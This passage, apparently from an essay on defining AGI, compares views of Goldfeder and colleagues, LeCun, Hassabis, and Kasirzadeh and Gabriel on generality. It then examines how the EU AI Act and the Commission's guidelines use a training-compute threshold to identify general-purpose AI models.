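Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to learn to outperform people at any task they can do and to learn useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns. They expect such systems to contain many specialised parts, and they doubt that one AI will ever be the best at both folding proteins and folding laundry.

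The evidence on specialisation is mixed. AlphaFold supports the case for it, but Physical Intelligence's π0.7 generally matched specialist robot models, including on laundry tasks, and general-purpose language models produced the leading mathematical results of 2026.

Goldfeder and colleagues' proposal also keeps much of what other researchers mean by generality. They acknowledge that it is most similar to Chollet's definition, except that they don't call it general and don't want to measure progress against people. A fixed bundle would fail both tests. They have therefore given a reason to drop the word "general", but they still distinguish systems that can adapt to new tasks from those that can't. They leave open which tasks count as useful.

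### General and universal intelligence

LeCun's view led to a public argument in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he made the remark on a podcast, where he said human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence".

Universal intelligence, in this sense, would do well in every possible environment. Hassabis accepted that, under the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he said a general system has a design that could in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and large AI models are both approximately like this.

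The distinction between general and universal intelligence is sensible. People call a hospital general even though it doesn't treat every illness. Most definitions of AGI don't require universal intelligence, so proving that universal intelligence is impossible doesn't show that AGI is impossible.

Hassabis's argument about computation is less convincing. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. A second objection, which matters more for bundles, is that an ordinary laptop with unlimited memory could run any program, including a general one if it exists, but isn't general if it contains only a chess program. Generality depends on whether the system can find the right program for a new problem in a reasonable time.

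They also disagreed about what chess shows. LeCun said people are bad at it because they can't remember enough possible moves. Hassabis answered that it was amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all. Both are right, but Hassabis's point seems more relevant to generality, because a chess engine that beats every human player would never have invented the game.

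LeCun still distinguishes between kinds of system. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports his later view that a system shows real intelligence when it solves new problems without prior training, and that current language models therefore aren't intelligent. A person can evidently reject the term "general intelligence" and still think that having many skills isn't enough to make a system intelligent.

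### Degrees of generality

Someone who accepts that some systems are more general than others can still deny that there is a line. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel take this position in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, which defines their five levels of generality as follows:

| Level | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | One task, with no transfer even to closely related ones |
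| 2 | A group of closely related tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | Tasks in several domains that need different abilities |
| 4 | Tasks in most domains of human thought |
| 5 | All human cognitive tasks |

They place AlphaGo at level 1 and ChatGPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, at level 3. A website with separate programs for chess, translation and composing music could also reach level 3.

As Scientific American points out, the levels proposed by Morris and colleagues don't specify how many tasks a system must be able to do to count as general. Any number would be somewhat arbitrary. If a bundle of 1,000 programs is narrow, adding one more program for identifying birds will not make it general, and the same seems true of the next addition.

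The ends of a gradual scale can still differ. Noon and midnight are clearly different, even though nobody can name the second when day becomes night. It is harder to decide what the scale should measure. If it measures breadth, a bundle of programs can move up it by adding one program at a time. If it measures how well a system copes with new tasks, adding a program for identifying birds barely moves the bundle, while adding one that can learn might move it a long way.

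Human effort is one way to measure this. Suppose engineers need a month, or about 160 hours, to add a new task to a bundle, while a user can explain the same task to a language model in ten minutes. Adding the task to the bundle then takes almost 1,000 times as much human work. A difference that large matters more than the fact that Kriuk would call both systems narrow.

### The line in European law

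Legislators can't always leave a question of degree open, because they have to decide which companies a law applies to. The European Union's AI Act places special duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models". It defines these as models that display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many other products. The Act doesn't define how much generality is significant.

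The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide a more practical test. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model normally counts as general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

- Its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations.
- It can generate language, or can turn text into images or video.

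The Commission says this amount of computation is typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large training set. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a model of that size would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. By the same rule, Gato's training took about 4 × 10²¹ operations, well below the threshold.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison, shows that an earlier working paper had suggested a threshold of 10²², a tenth of the figure the Commission later set. A tenfold change in a few months suggests that the Commission chose the number for convenience, not because it marks where generality begins.

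The test treats computing power as evidence of generality, not its definition, so it allows exceptions in both directions. A model above the threshold may fall outside the law if it lacks significant generality, and one below it may still count if it can do a wide range of tasks well. The guidelines give examples of models that don't qualify even with training far above the threshold, including one that can only transcribe speech and others that play chess or video games, or model the weather. The speech model meets both conditions, since it produces text, but the Commission excludes it because it can do only a narrow set of tasks.

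The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the classification has mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's duties with fines. The duties have applied since August 2025, though companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

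European law distinguishes a model from a system, which is a product that may contain several models, and it calls a system general-purpose only if it is based on a general-purpose model. A bundle of thousands of narrow models, with simple rules for choosing between them, would apparently not qualify, however many tasks it could do. The law therefore seems to support the premise that a bundle is narrow, but its test depends on what is inside the product, and the breadth criterion was meant to make looking inside unnecessary.
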